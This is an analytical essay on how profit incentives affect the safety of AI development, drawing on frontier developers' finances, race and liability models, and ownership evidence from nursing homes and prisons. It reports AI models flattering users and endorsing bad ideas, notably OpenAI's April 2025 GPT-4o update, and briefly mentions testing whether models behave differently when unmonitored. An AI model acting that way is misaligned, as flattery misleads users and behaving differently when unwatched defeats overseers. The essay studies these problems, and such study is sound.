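# Changing the Profit Incentives Behind AI: Which Institutions Could Redirect Its Development

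## What profit incentives are and how they reach AI developers

Profit incentives are the rewards and pressures that lead a company to prefer whatever earns money for its owners. They matter for artificial intelligence because private companies train most of the world's most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known frontier developers, meaning organizations that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Training is so expensive that a developer needs either a rich parent company or many investors, and investors want back more than they put in. Many critics hold that profit incentives make AI less safe and less humane than it could be. Politicians, campaigners, economists and some developers have proposed remedies, including unusual company charters, public ownership, new taxes and strikes.

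An incentive is anything that makes a choice more or less rewarding for the person making it. Much of the criticism concerns harms that fall on other people. Economists use the term externalities for harms or benefits of an activity that fall on people other than those who decide on it. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write convincing emails, the developer collects the subscription fee while the victim loses their savings. A developer that publishes a good method for catching dishonest behaviour in models benefits its rivals, who pay nothing for it. A company that cares only about profit has little reason to consider such effects unless a law, a contract or an angry customer makes them affect its profits. In the discussion of remedies, a lever is an institution or rule that can change what AI developers find worthwhile or what they are free to do.

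### Ownership, investors and competition

The phrase "capitalist incentives" conflates private ownership, investors who expect a return, and competition for customers. These often occur together, but they don't have to. A family bakery has a private owner and competitors but no outside investors. A charity hospital has no shareholders, yet it competes for patients and can go bankrupt. A drug company with a patent on the only treatment for a disease has demanding investors but no competitors for that treatment until the patent expires.

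A reform that removes one of these pressures may leave the others as strong as before. A frontier developer that became a charity could still lose customers to a cheaper rival, and one that gained a monopoly would still have shareholders who want a return.

Ownership combines control rights, the power to decide what a company does, with cash-flow rights, the claim on the money it makes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes an unusually clear separation of the two. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on the profits. Another class of stock carries a full claim on the profits and almost no votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated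 public purpose alongside the shareholders' returns.

An organisation can use markets without having a profit incentive, as a public laboratory does when it buys electricity. Switzerland's public universities, research funders and supercomputing centres built the language model Apertus, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders offer as their best example of AI made for the public interest. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) write that the developers used existing public computers and licensed data, and that nobody expected a private return.

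Economic growth is also different from profit. A government can pursue growth through state-owned firms, and a company can make money in ways that add nothing to national output, for instance by out-advertising a competitor whose product is equally good.

Rivalry between states is the hardest of these to separate from profit, because it pushes in some of the same directions. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the largest AI companies should hand half their stock to a public fund, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the idea as nationalisation. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Sacks warned America could beat China in the AI race and still end up with a Chinese-style system of social control. Both the race and the fear of what it might justify would exist even if AI companies had no shareholders. A government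 that owned every American developer might well push them harder. State aims can also guide private companies. According to Schneier and Sanders, the Chinese state encourages private technology companies to build small, cheap models and give them away, partly in the hope of national influence.

### The money

Frontier developers earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models, through subscriptions or usage fees. Their main expense is computing power ("compute"), which includes specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. Results for the third quarter of 2026 show the scale of this revenue and spending. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents and unnamed insiders, through newspaper reports gathered in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate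 doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's come from its amended share-sale filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, second quarter 2026 | $6.7bn | $11.6bn |
| Revenue, third quarter 2026 | $10bn | $17bn |
| Operating loss, third quarter, including pay in shares | about $13.5bn | $567m |
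| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter (leaves out pay in shares) | −109% | 15% |

The revenue gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. But the gap in losses is real. Even excluding stock-based pay, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before.

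OpenAI spends more than it takes in and needs outside money to cover the difference. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The compute target it gave investors also rose, from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion by July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Investors have hesitated. According to Dina's December report, OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and investors had extra time to decide. The company has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and two investors thought it might have to sell shares to the public at a lower valuation.

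Investors can influence a company without casting a vote. OpenAI has told its investors to expect revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, three times the 2026 figure. If its managers held back a popular product for six months of extra safety work, revenue would fall short of that forecast, and they would have to ask the same investors, who were already unsure, for the missing money. A large loss doesn't by itself make a company careless, but it does mean the company can forgo income only if its investors are willing to wait.

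Anthropic is in a much more comfortable position. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and it attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to compute bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under long contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion alongside that revenue for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, traces the loss in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* to an accounting rule that required the company to revalue notes that convert into shares, because its shares had become more valuable. The company did not spend that amount in cash, and at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

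The pressure on Anthropic comes from its spending commitments. The amended filing lists about $895.4 billion of them, mostly for compute and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concluded that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup the spending. A developer with such contracts has largely given up the option of staying small, unless it could resell the capacity.

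Competition affects both the companies' revenue and what they choose to build. Between the second and third quarters, price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue, while OpenAI won back customers partly through aggressive price cuts. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Many safety researchers consider this work among the most dangerous there is, and a cautious company might prefer to avoid it, but according to the filing, Anthropic must do it to stay in business.

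Since 19 November 2026 Anthropic has also had public shareholders. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Amazon owned nearly 15% of the company and Google about 14%. Both also sell Anthropic compute, and Google trains competing models. Investors therefore do not always share a single interest. Google gains when Anthropic's shares rise or when Anthropic rents more of its machines, but loses when Anthropic takes its customers.

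The staff are investors too. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's registration forms that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the listing price, the total came to nearly $250 billion, in a company of about 5,300 people. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of these holdings by about $2.9 billion, or about half a million dollars per employee if current staff hold all of it. If delaying a launch would lower the share price, an engineer who argues for the delay is also arguing, in a small way, against their colleagues' financial interests.

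People respond differently to money. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, have pledged to give away 80% of their shares (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*). The pledge weakens their personal profit motive, but they still have an interest in a high share price because it now affects how much they can give to charity.

### Safer and more humane

"Safer" and "more humane" are different aims. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, where the people responsible for an AI system cannot stop it from acting against their wishes. AI is safer, then, if it causes fewer accidents,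 is harder to misuse and is less likely to escape control.

AI is more humane if it is better for its users, for workers and for the other people it affects. Making AI more humane overlaps with reducing what the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls systemic risks, which are effects on the labour market and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. It also covers privacy, bias, copyright and environmental damage, which the report left out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI capabilities.

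A policy can make AI safer without helping to share its benefits, or the reverse. A law that made developers pay in full for any disaster their systems caused might make models far more reliable, but a more reliable model is also a better replacement for a call-centre worker. A tax on AI profits that paid for retraining would help that worker but leave the model as easy to misuse as before. Sometimes the two aims conflict. Letting anyone download a model gives poorer users and small firms something they could not otherwise afford, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards.

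### Direction and pace

The direction of AI development is which systems developers build, for whom and with what safeguards, and its pace is how fast they build them. Schneier and Sanders illustrate direction with an imaginary AI assistant for a doctor. In one future, the assistant gives the doctor more time to sit with patients, listen to them and explain things. In the other, the practice's managers give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors. The technology could be identical in both futures, and Schneier and Sanders conclude that market incentives determine which one happens.

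Market incentives seem to explain most, but not all, of why employers might replace staff with AI. A public health service with a shrinking budget has no shareholders, but it might still dismiss doctors after buying an AI assistant. The managers who buy the assistant make that decision, not the company that develops it. Changing only the ownership of OpenAI or Anthropic would affect those managers indirectly, through the product's design and pricing. An assistant that takes notes during consultations lends itself to different uses than one that sees patients alone. A developer that charges per doctor has a reason to want more doctors employed, which it wouldn't have if it charged per patient.

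Schneier and Sanders want to steer AI rather than slow it down. They think that proposals to pause research or stop building data centres mistake a social problem for a technical one, and that China's success with freely available models makes any pledge to scale back futile. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that safeguards take time to invent, so if AI develops fast enough, some of the better directions will be out of reach. The distinction between steering and slowing is still useful, but a single measure can do both, as when three months of compulsory testing before release acts as a safeguard and also delays the release.

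### Four questions to ask of a lever

If a developer's board voluntarily adopted that testing rule, the rule would change when the product was released and perhaps, if the tests went badly, whether it was released at all. It wouldn't change what the company trains or what a medical practice later does with the product. Some proposals do even less, because they change who receives the profits but leave every decision about AI with the people who made it before.

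Who can enforce the rule also matters. If only the board can, the people who lose money from the delay are policing themselves. A regulator, a court, an outside trustee or employees willing to stop work might each enforce it better, provided they can find out what the company is doing and have the power to act.

Competition can also make the rule hard to keep. A rival without such a rule can release its model three months earlier, and the price cuts of 2026 suggest that customers do switch developers. The careful developer may then drop the rule, or it may keep the rule and lose customers, leaving more of the public using models that nobody tested for three months.

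The last question is how long the measure will last. A board can usually repeal what a board adopted, and new directors, new owners or a new government may have different priorities. Money also matters, because an organization with $146.6 billion in reserve can keep a costly promise more easily than one struggling to close a funding round.

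## The argument that profit makes AI less safe, premise by premise

The case for changing AI companies' incentives rests on an argument that critics seldom write out in full. It has four premises:

1. Developers bear only part of the harm they cause.
2. Competition punishes any developer that spends time on safety.
3. Customers and advertisers reward traits that harm users.
4. Changing the incentives would therefore change the outcome.

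A person can accept some of these premises and reject the others. For example, someone who accepts only the first might want victims to be able to sue developers but see no need to slow developers down, while someone who accepts only the second might want a truce between developers that leaves their profits alone.

### Premise 1: developers bear only part of the harm

Hardly anyone disputes this premise for harms such as fraud, which fall on strangers. But some harms also cost the seller money. An airline loses money when its chatbot misleads passengers, so it will pay more for an accurate one. Defenders of markets therefore argue that buyers pay for reliability and that a company seeking profit will supply it.

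Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a mathematical model of how far this goes. One provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms build it into their products. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine, and the provider does not. The companies then act in a fixed order:

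1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer, for instance by collecting more training examples.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to pay for itself, which improves only its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Economists solve such a game backwards from the last step. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Those customers are no gain to the industry as a whole, but competition for them leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

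With enough similar competitors, it even exceeds the level that is best for companies and consumers combined, not counting the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Under Tsoy's formula, this takes three agencies if their products are nearly interchangeable (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and eight if their interchangeability is 0.5.

The provider is in a worse position, because it pays the full cost of its investment and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose $1 million of safety training would save ten agencies $150,000 each. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider can raise its fees by half the savings, or $750,000, and would lose $250,000. It therefore doesn't invest, even though the agencies would have gained by paying the whole million themselves. They don't offer to, because each one bargains alone and only after the provider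 has decided. So the frontier developer is the one that underinvests, even in preventing harm that its customers notice and dislike.

When there are only a few agencies, adding another can lower total safety spending, because competition reduces their profits and therefore how much they gain from avoiding accidents. When there are many, the provider's spending matters most because it benefits all of them at once, and each new agency raises total safety spending.

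In the model, an accident matters only if it costs someone in the supply chain money. Tsoy uses *b* for how much a lack of safety training adds to an agency's costs. As *b* falls towards zero, so does the agency's reason to spend money on safety training. *b* may be large when a misled customer complains in public, but it is zero when a stranger with no legal claim loses savings to a fraud. The model therefore supports the market's defenders on bad travel advice and their critics on fraud.

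Fines can raise *b*, but moving an existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges the agencies more to cover it. Adding new liability for the provider raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly reduces everyone's profits and the money available for safety.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. The accidents in the model are small and frequent, and they become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows, so customers have many chances to notice and punish a careless firm. An AI system that helped someone release a dangerous virus might do so only once, and the damage could exceed the developer's total assets. Tsoy also assumes that AI gives a firm a cost advantage too small to drive its competitors out of business. Investors in frontier developers are hoping for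 a much larger advantage, and a large enough prize changes how companies treat safety.

### Premise 2: competition punishes caution

In the best-known model of this problem, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model includes no customers. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

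A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two companies, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither company knows how capable either of them is. If both take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of winning with an AI that is sure to work, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one company cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Both companies therefore have a reason to cut safety.

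The cuts stop when both companies reach a safety level of 0.5. Each now expects 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one company cut further to 0.4, it would expect 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24. If it went back up to 0.6, it would expect 0.405 × 0.6, also about 0.24. Neither company can gain by changing its safety level alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Both are worse off than when they were careful, and the probability of a disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

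In general, *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), where *n* is the number of teams and *s* cannot exceed 1. If the two companies mind losing only half as much, so that *e* is 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. With five companies, the risk is 80% at full enmity and 60% at half that level. In the two-company race, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each company knows its own capability before it chooses, or knows both companies' capabilities, so openness about who is ahead doesn't necessarily improve safety.

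The formula doesn't include profit. Enmity might come from the fear that a rival will take the whole market, but it could equally come from national rivalry or personal dislike between scientists. Profit matters to the extent that losing a commercial race leaves a company with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies that agree to share exceptionally large profits, so that the losers would also benefit if another company succeeded safely.

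The race model also assumes that safety always slows development. That is too simple, because customers will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, as Tsoy's agencies show. The race model fits best when a precaution delays a release and customers wouldn't notice if it were skipped, such as an extra month spent checking whether an AI model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored.

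Even a company that fears disaster may not slow down. In standard investment theory, a company facing a large, uncertain loss should wait until it knows more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this advice fails when the loss would hit every competitor, whoever caused it. If a company expects its rival to launch a dangerous system anyway, it expects to suffer the catastrophe whether or not it launches first, so only the prize for being first affects its decision. But if its own delay would make its rival delay too, the danger is again a reason to wait.

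Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired volunteers, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a game. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

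The main predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% didn't play more safely than people facing 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. A rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. Players who were behind also took more risks than those ahead, though this result was statistically weaker and depended on how the analysis treated the first round.

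The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the results are weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment. Unlike AI developers, the participants were individuals with no investors or colleagues, and the danger fell on the players themselves rather than on strangers. Still, the results suggest that a rival's behaviour can matter more than the size of the danger, so clearer warnings may not be enough.

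Several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading AI developers in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. They included members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. People who resign are not a random sample of staff, but these researchers did see the decisions being made.

### Premise 3: customers and advertisers reward harmful traits

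In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried the update before its release tended to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

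Users had rewarded flattery with their clicks, and OpenAI had trained the model on those clicks. Public embarrassment then quickly put pressure on the company to make the model less flattering. But the demand for flattery was real. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users complained about losing the older model that the company brought it back for paying customers.

Excessive agreement and flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, extended beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on several kinds of personal question. For one set, they used an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not at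 fault in 51% of these cases.

Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more neutral one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The final version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Science* under the same title, with 2,405 participants across three experiments. In that version, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

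This is good evidence that people can like something bad for their judgment. The harm may extend to how they feel about other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the finding in its title on studies that compared flattering chatbots with neutral ones that offered several points of view.

It's less clear that flattery earns money. People who say they would use a chatbot again may not renew a subscription, and some customers dislike being flattered. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users discussing the problem considered it more irritating than harmful, and complained that opening compliments wasted their time. About 1.4% of the discussion raised concerns related to addiction. That figure measures what people chose to write about, so the share of users who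 become dependent could be higher or lower.

The incentive to flatter users also depends on who is paying. A software company that buys a coding assistant loses money if the assistant praises broken code, but a lonely person who pays for an AI companion may prefer flattery, and nobody else in the conversation will object. A developer that sells mostly to businesses therefore has less reason to tolerate flattery than one that sells mostly to individuals, even if both want profit equally.

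Advertising would change the incentive again. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users of its free and cheapest versions, and promised that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Even if it keeps that promise, advertising would give it a reason to prolong conversations, because users who see advertisements bring in more money the longer they stay. A subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month brings in the same money however many messages they send, and each extra message costs money to answer. So far, this is an inference from how advertising makes money and from the history of social media. There is much less evidence that advertising has made chatbots worse than there is on flattery.

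In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders classify flattery and overconfident answers as technological problems. They think developers could fix both but have chosen to please users instead, after making faster progress on problems they cared about more, such as getting models to use the web and email reliably. Cheng and colleagues place more weight on the incentive, since flattery keeps users coming back and developers train models on what users like. The two explanations are compatible but have different consequences for reform. A publicly owned chatbot could flatter people just as much if its managers had to show high usage figures and trained it on users' ratings.

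### Premise 4: changing the incentives would change the outcome

Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth could be false, because some other pressure might produce the same result. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to find out which pressure causes most of the harm by removing one at a time from a model of three racing developers. The model covers the "takeoff period" between an AI that can do a machine-learning engineer's job and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

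Each of the three developers chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three developers, yet each takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The race takes 18 months, while the same progress takes 69 months under a common rule that binds all three.

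| Situation in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| They choose separately, but arriving early wins nothing | 0.33% | 12% |
| One common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 81% |

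Removing the reward for arriving first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. But if developers already take into account all the danger they add, removing the reward closes only 39% of the original gap. The reward and the failure to count that danger each make the other's effect worse, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the gap.

The numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25%, the two shares fall to 69% and 20%. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the developers would spend half their compute on research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be to produce such a race, but it doesn't measure the actual pull.

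Gan's common rule is chosen to maximize the three companies' combined earnings, without counting anyone else's losses. Developers that cared only about profit would still slow down almost fourfold, cutting the risk from 75% to 6%, if they could bind one another to do it. Three charities that each badly wanted to be first might race as recklessly as three companies. On this model, changing who received the profits would do little for safety if the contest stayed in place. Reforming a single company would also do little, because the risk falls only to 57% if one developer slows to the common pace by itself.

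Making research public could have a larger effect. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But in practice, publication is late and incomplete, and it also reaches foreign competitors.

In 2021 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about ..." Schneier and Sanders quote him with approval and take him to mean that people fear whoever controls the technology and what they might do with it. That seems right about the fear of losing one's job to a machine, or of a chatbot company selling one's secrets. It works less well for the fear that nobody will be able to control the machine, because rivals compete even without a profit motive. Soviet facilities had no shareholders, yet anthrax escaped from a military laboratory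 in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival state.

Chiang's defenders can reasonably reply that a government has to worry about unemployment and unrest as well as power, while a company that sells a replacement for workers collects the fees and leaves the unemployment to others. Companies might therefore push AI harder than states would, even if states pushed it too. The Soviet cases show that removing profit isn't enough to ensure safety, but removing it could still help.

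O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious version of the argument in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They think that alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, will fail unless the economy itself serves human wellbeing and stays within environmental limits. The group belongs to the post-growth school, whose members want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth. Besides losing control of AI, they worry about energy use, inequality and the loss of meaningful work. They compared estimates of how exposed 417 occupations are to automation. In the 2013 estimates the most exposed jobs tended to be the least satisfying, but in the 2023 estimates that pattern had weakened or even reversed.

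Their remedies include turning the main AI companies into not-for-profit bodies, capping data centres' energy use, and favouring AI tools that people operate over agents that act by themselves. They also want to replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several needs adequately without pushing any one goal to the extreme.

One weak step in the argument is O'Neill and colleagues' fear that an economy devoted to growth would train its AI systems to pursue growth, perhaps at humanity's expense. Developers train models to predict text, please the people who rate their answers and complete tasks, not to raise national output. What customers buy can influence how a model behaves, for example by rewarding flattery, but that falls well short of giving the model the goal of economic growth.

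Economists object more generally that a government can put a price on an externality without replacing capitalism. If a data centre's pollution does $10 million of damage a year, a $10 million tax makes its owner treat the damage as a cost of doing business. O'Neill and colleagues themselves recommend such taxes, and Schneier and Sanders in effect do too when they say that companies should pay the energy and environmental costs of AI development. Pricing works much less well when nobody knows how large the harm is until it happens, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. The economists have the better case on electricity and water, but on loss of control they would need to explain who would set the price and who could still collect it after a catastrophe.

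Schneier and Sanders also want strong enforcement of antitrust law to break up or restrain dominant companies. Their wish to spread power conflicts with the race models. In Gan's calculation, going from two developers to four raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. Tsoy's model partly supports Schneier and Sanders, because competition among the firms that use AI makes them spend more on preventing everyday mistakes. Antitrust enforcement might therefore make sense for companies that build products on top of AI models but be dangerous for companies racing to build the most capable ones. Treating the two groups differently would be hard in practice, because frontier developers do both.

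The journalist Garrison Lovely agrees with much of the diagnosis. In a 2024 essay, Lovely described the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity". Lovely's 2026 book *Obsolete* argues that a few people with enormous resources are trying to make human labour unnecessary. Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), notes that Lovely treats this as a problem of political economy and points out that the companies have been candid about the aim. Lovely expects unregulated competitors to work on alignment only as far as it helps them compete, and proposes the blunter remedy of stopping the project.

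A ban may well be easier than ending the profit motive, which people have fought over for more than 150 years without agreeing on a replacement. To ban the most dangerous AI research, lawmakers would have to define one activity, and inspectors would have to find the few places with enough computing power for it. Hospitals, farms and software companies could go on earning profits. But AI companies and their investors would still want the money they had expected to make just as much, and they could spend some of what they already have on evading the law or getting it repealed.

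## What other industries show about ownership and safety

AI is too young an industry to show what happens to safety when a developer's owners change, but older industries have a longer record. In the United States, different kinds of owner run thousands of similar nursing homes, power plants and water utilities, and researchers have tracked accidents at some of them as ownership changed. Economists also have a theory of when the owner should matter, which implies that public ownership is better in some industries and private ownership in others.

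### Why a private owner may cut too much

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to do so. Its main example is a prison. A contract can specify the number of beds, but it can't list everything that makes a prison safe and decent. Ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. If a contract could cover everything, the government could give a company and a public employee the same instructions, and it wouldn't matter who owned the prison.

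In the model, the prison's manager can work on ideas that reduce costs but usually lower quality somewhat, or on ideas that improve quality. A private manager owns the business, so he or she can cut costs without approval and keep all the savings. To earn anything from better quality, however, the private manager must persuade the government to pay more, and the two sides split the gain. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of idea. The government weighs the harm to quality before it agrees to a cost cut, but the public manager gets a smaller reward for either kind of idea, because the government could replace the manager and still use part of the idea.

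Suppose that developing an idea takes $100,000 worth of the manager's effort, and that the government could get half the value of a public manager's idea without that manager. The two then bargain over the other half, and the public manager gets a quarter of the total. The table shows what each side gains after subtracting the cost of the effort.

| Idea | Society | Private manager | Public manager |
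| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employ fewer guards: saves $300,000, does $250,000 of harm | −$50,000 | +$200,000 | −$87,500 |
| Buy cheaper supplies: saves $300,000, does $50,000 of harm | +$150,000 | +$200,000 | −$37,500 |
| Train guards better: adds $300,000 of value | +$200,000 | +$50,000 | −$25,000 |

The private manager pursues all three ideas, including the harmful one, because the prisoners and the public bear the harm. The public manager pursues none of them, so society avoids a $50,000 loss but misses $350,000 of gains. If nobody else could carry out the public manager's ideas, that manager's share would rise to half, making the cheaper supplies and the training worth pursuing, but not the cut in guards.

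Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the saving. Without that assumption, public ownership can be better for society than private ownership even when the public manager does nothing. If cutting guards led to a riot that caused $700,000 of damage, society would lose a net $500,000 on that idea, more than it gained from the other two.

Competition can solve the problem if customers can judge quality. A company that made its product worse would have to lower its price or lose customers, so it would bear the harm itself. Private ownership causes harm when customers can't see quality and a contract can't define it. The theory also applies to companies that don't work for the government, because a regulator's rules are, in effect, another incomplete contract.

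All this assumes that the government wants what is best for the public. A corrupt politician might privatise a prison because the buyer can pay a larger bribe than a future warden could. A politician who wants the votes of public employees might keep the prison public even if a company would run it better.

### Nursing homes

Nursing homes come close to the theory's worst case for private ownership. Many patients are too ill to compare homes, and they tend to go to the nearest one. About three-quarters of the average American nursing home's revenue comes from the government, which pays a fixed daily rate regardless of the quality of care.

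*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened when private equity firms bought nursing homes. These firms buy companies mostly with borrowed money, try to raise their value quickly and usually sell them within three to seven years. The study covers about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. It follows 4.2 million patients whose short stays were covered by Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. About one in six of these patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

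A direct comparison, adjusted for patients' recorded illnesses and lasting differences between homes, found that deaths rose by only about 2% after a private equity firm bought a nursing home. But the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which could hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the distance between patients' houses and the nursing homes. People who live near a home owned by private equity are more likely to go there, whatever their health, so distance works a little like a lottery. With this method, the rise in deaths was 11%, or nearly two more deaths for every hundred patients.

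Staffing probably explains part of the increase in deaths, which was mostly among lower-risk patients. After a purchase, nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, lifting and talking to patients, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes added registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks, and the sickest patients seem to have received care as good as before. The homes' interest payments also more than tripled.

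In one of the largest private equity purchases of nursing homes, the Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the homes had to pay rent on them. The chain entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

One weakness of the 11% figure is that using distance corrects for differences between patients, but not for private equity firms' choice of which homes to buy. Other researchers have found less harm. Huang and Bowblis (2019) saw little sign of worse care after purchases of five chains in Ohio, though they didn't study deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2020) found that private equity owners increased nursing hours at homes facing strong competition and reduced them elsewhere, much as Hart and colleagues would expect.

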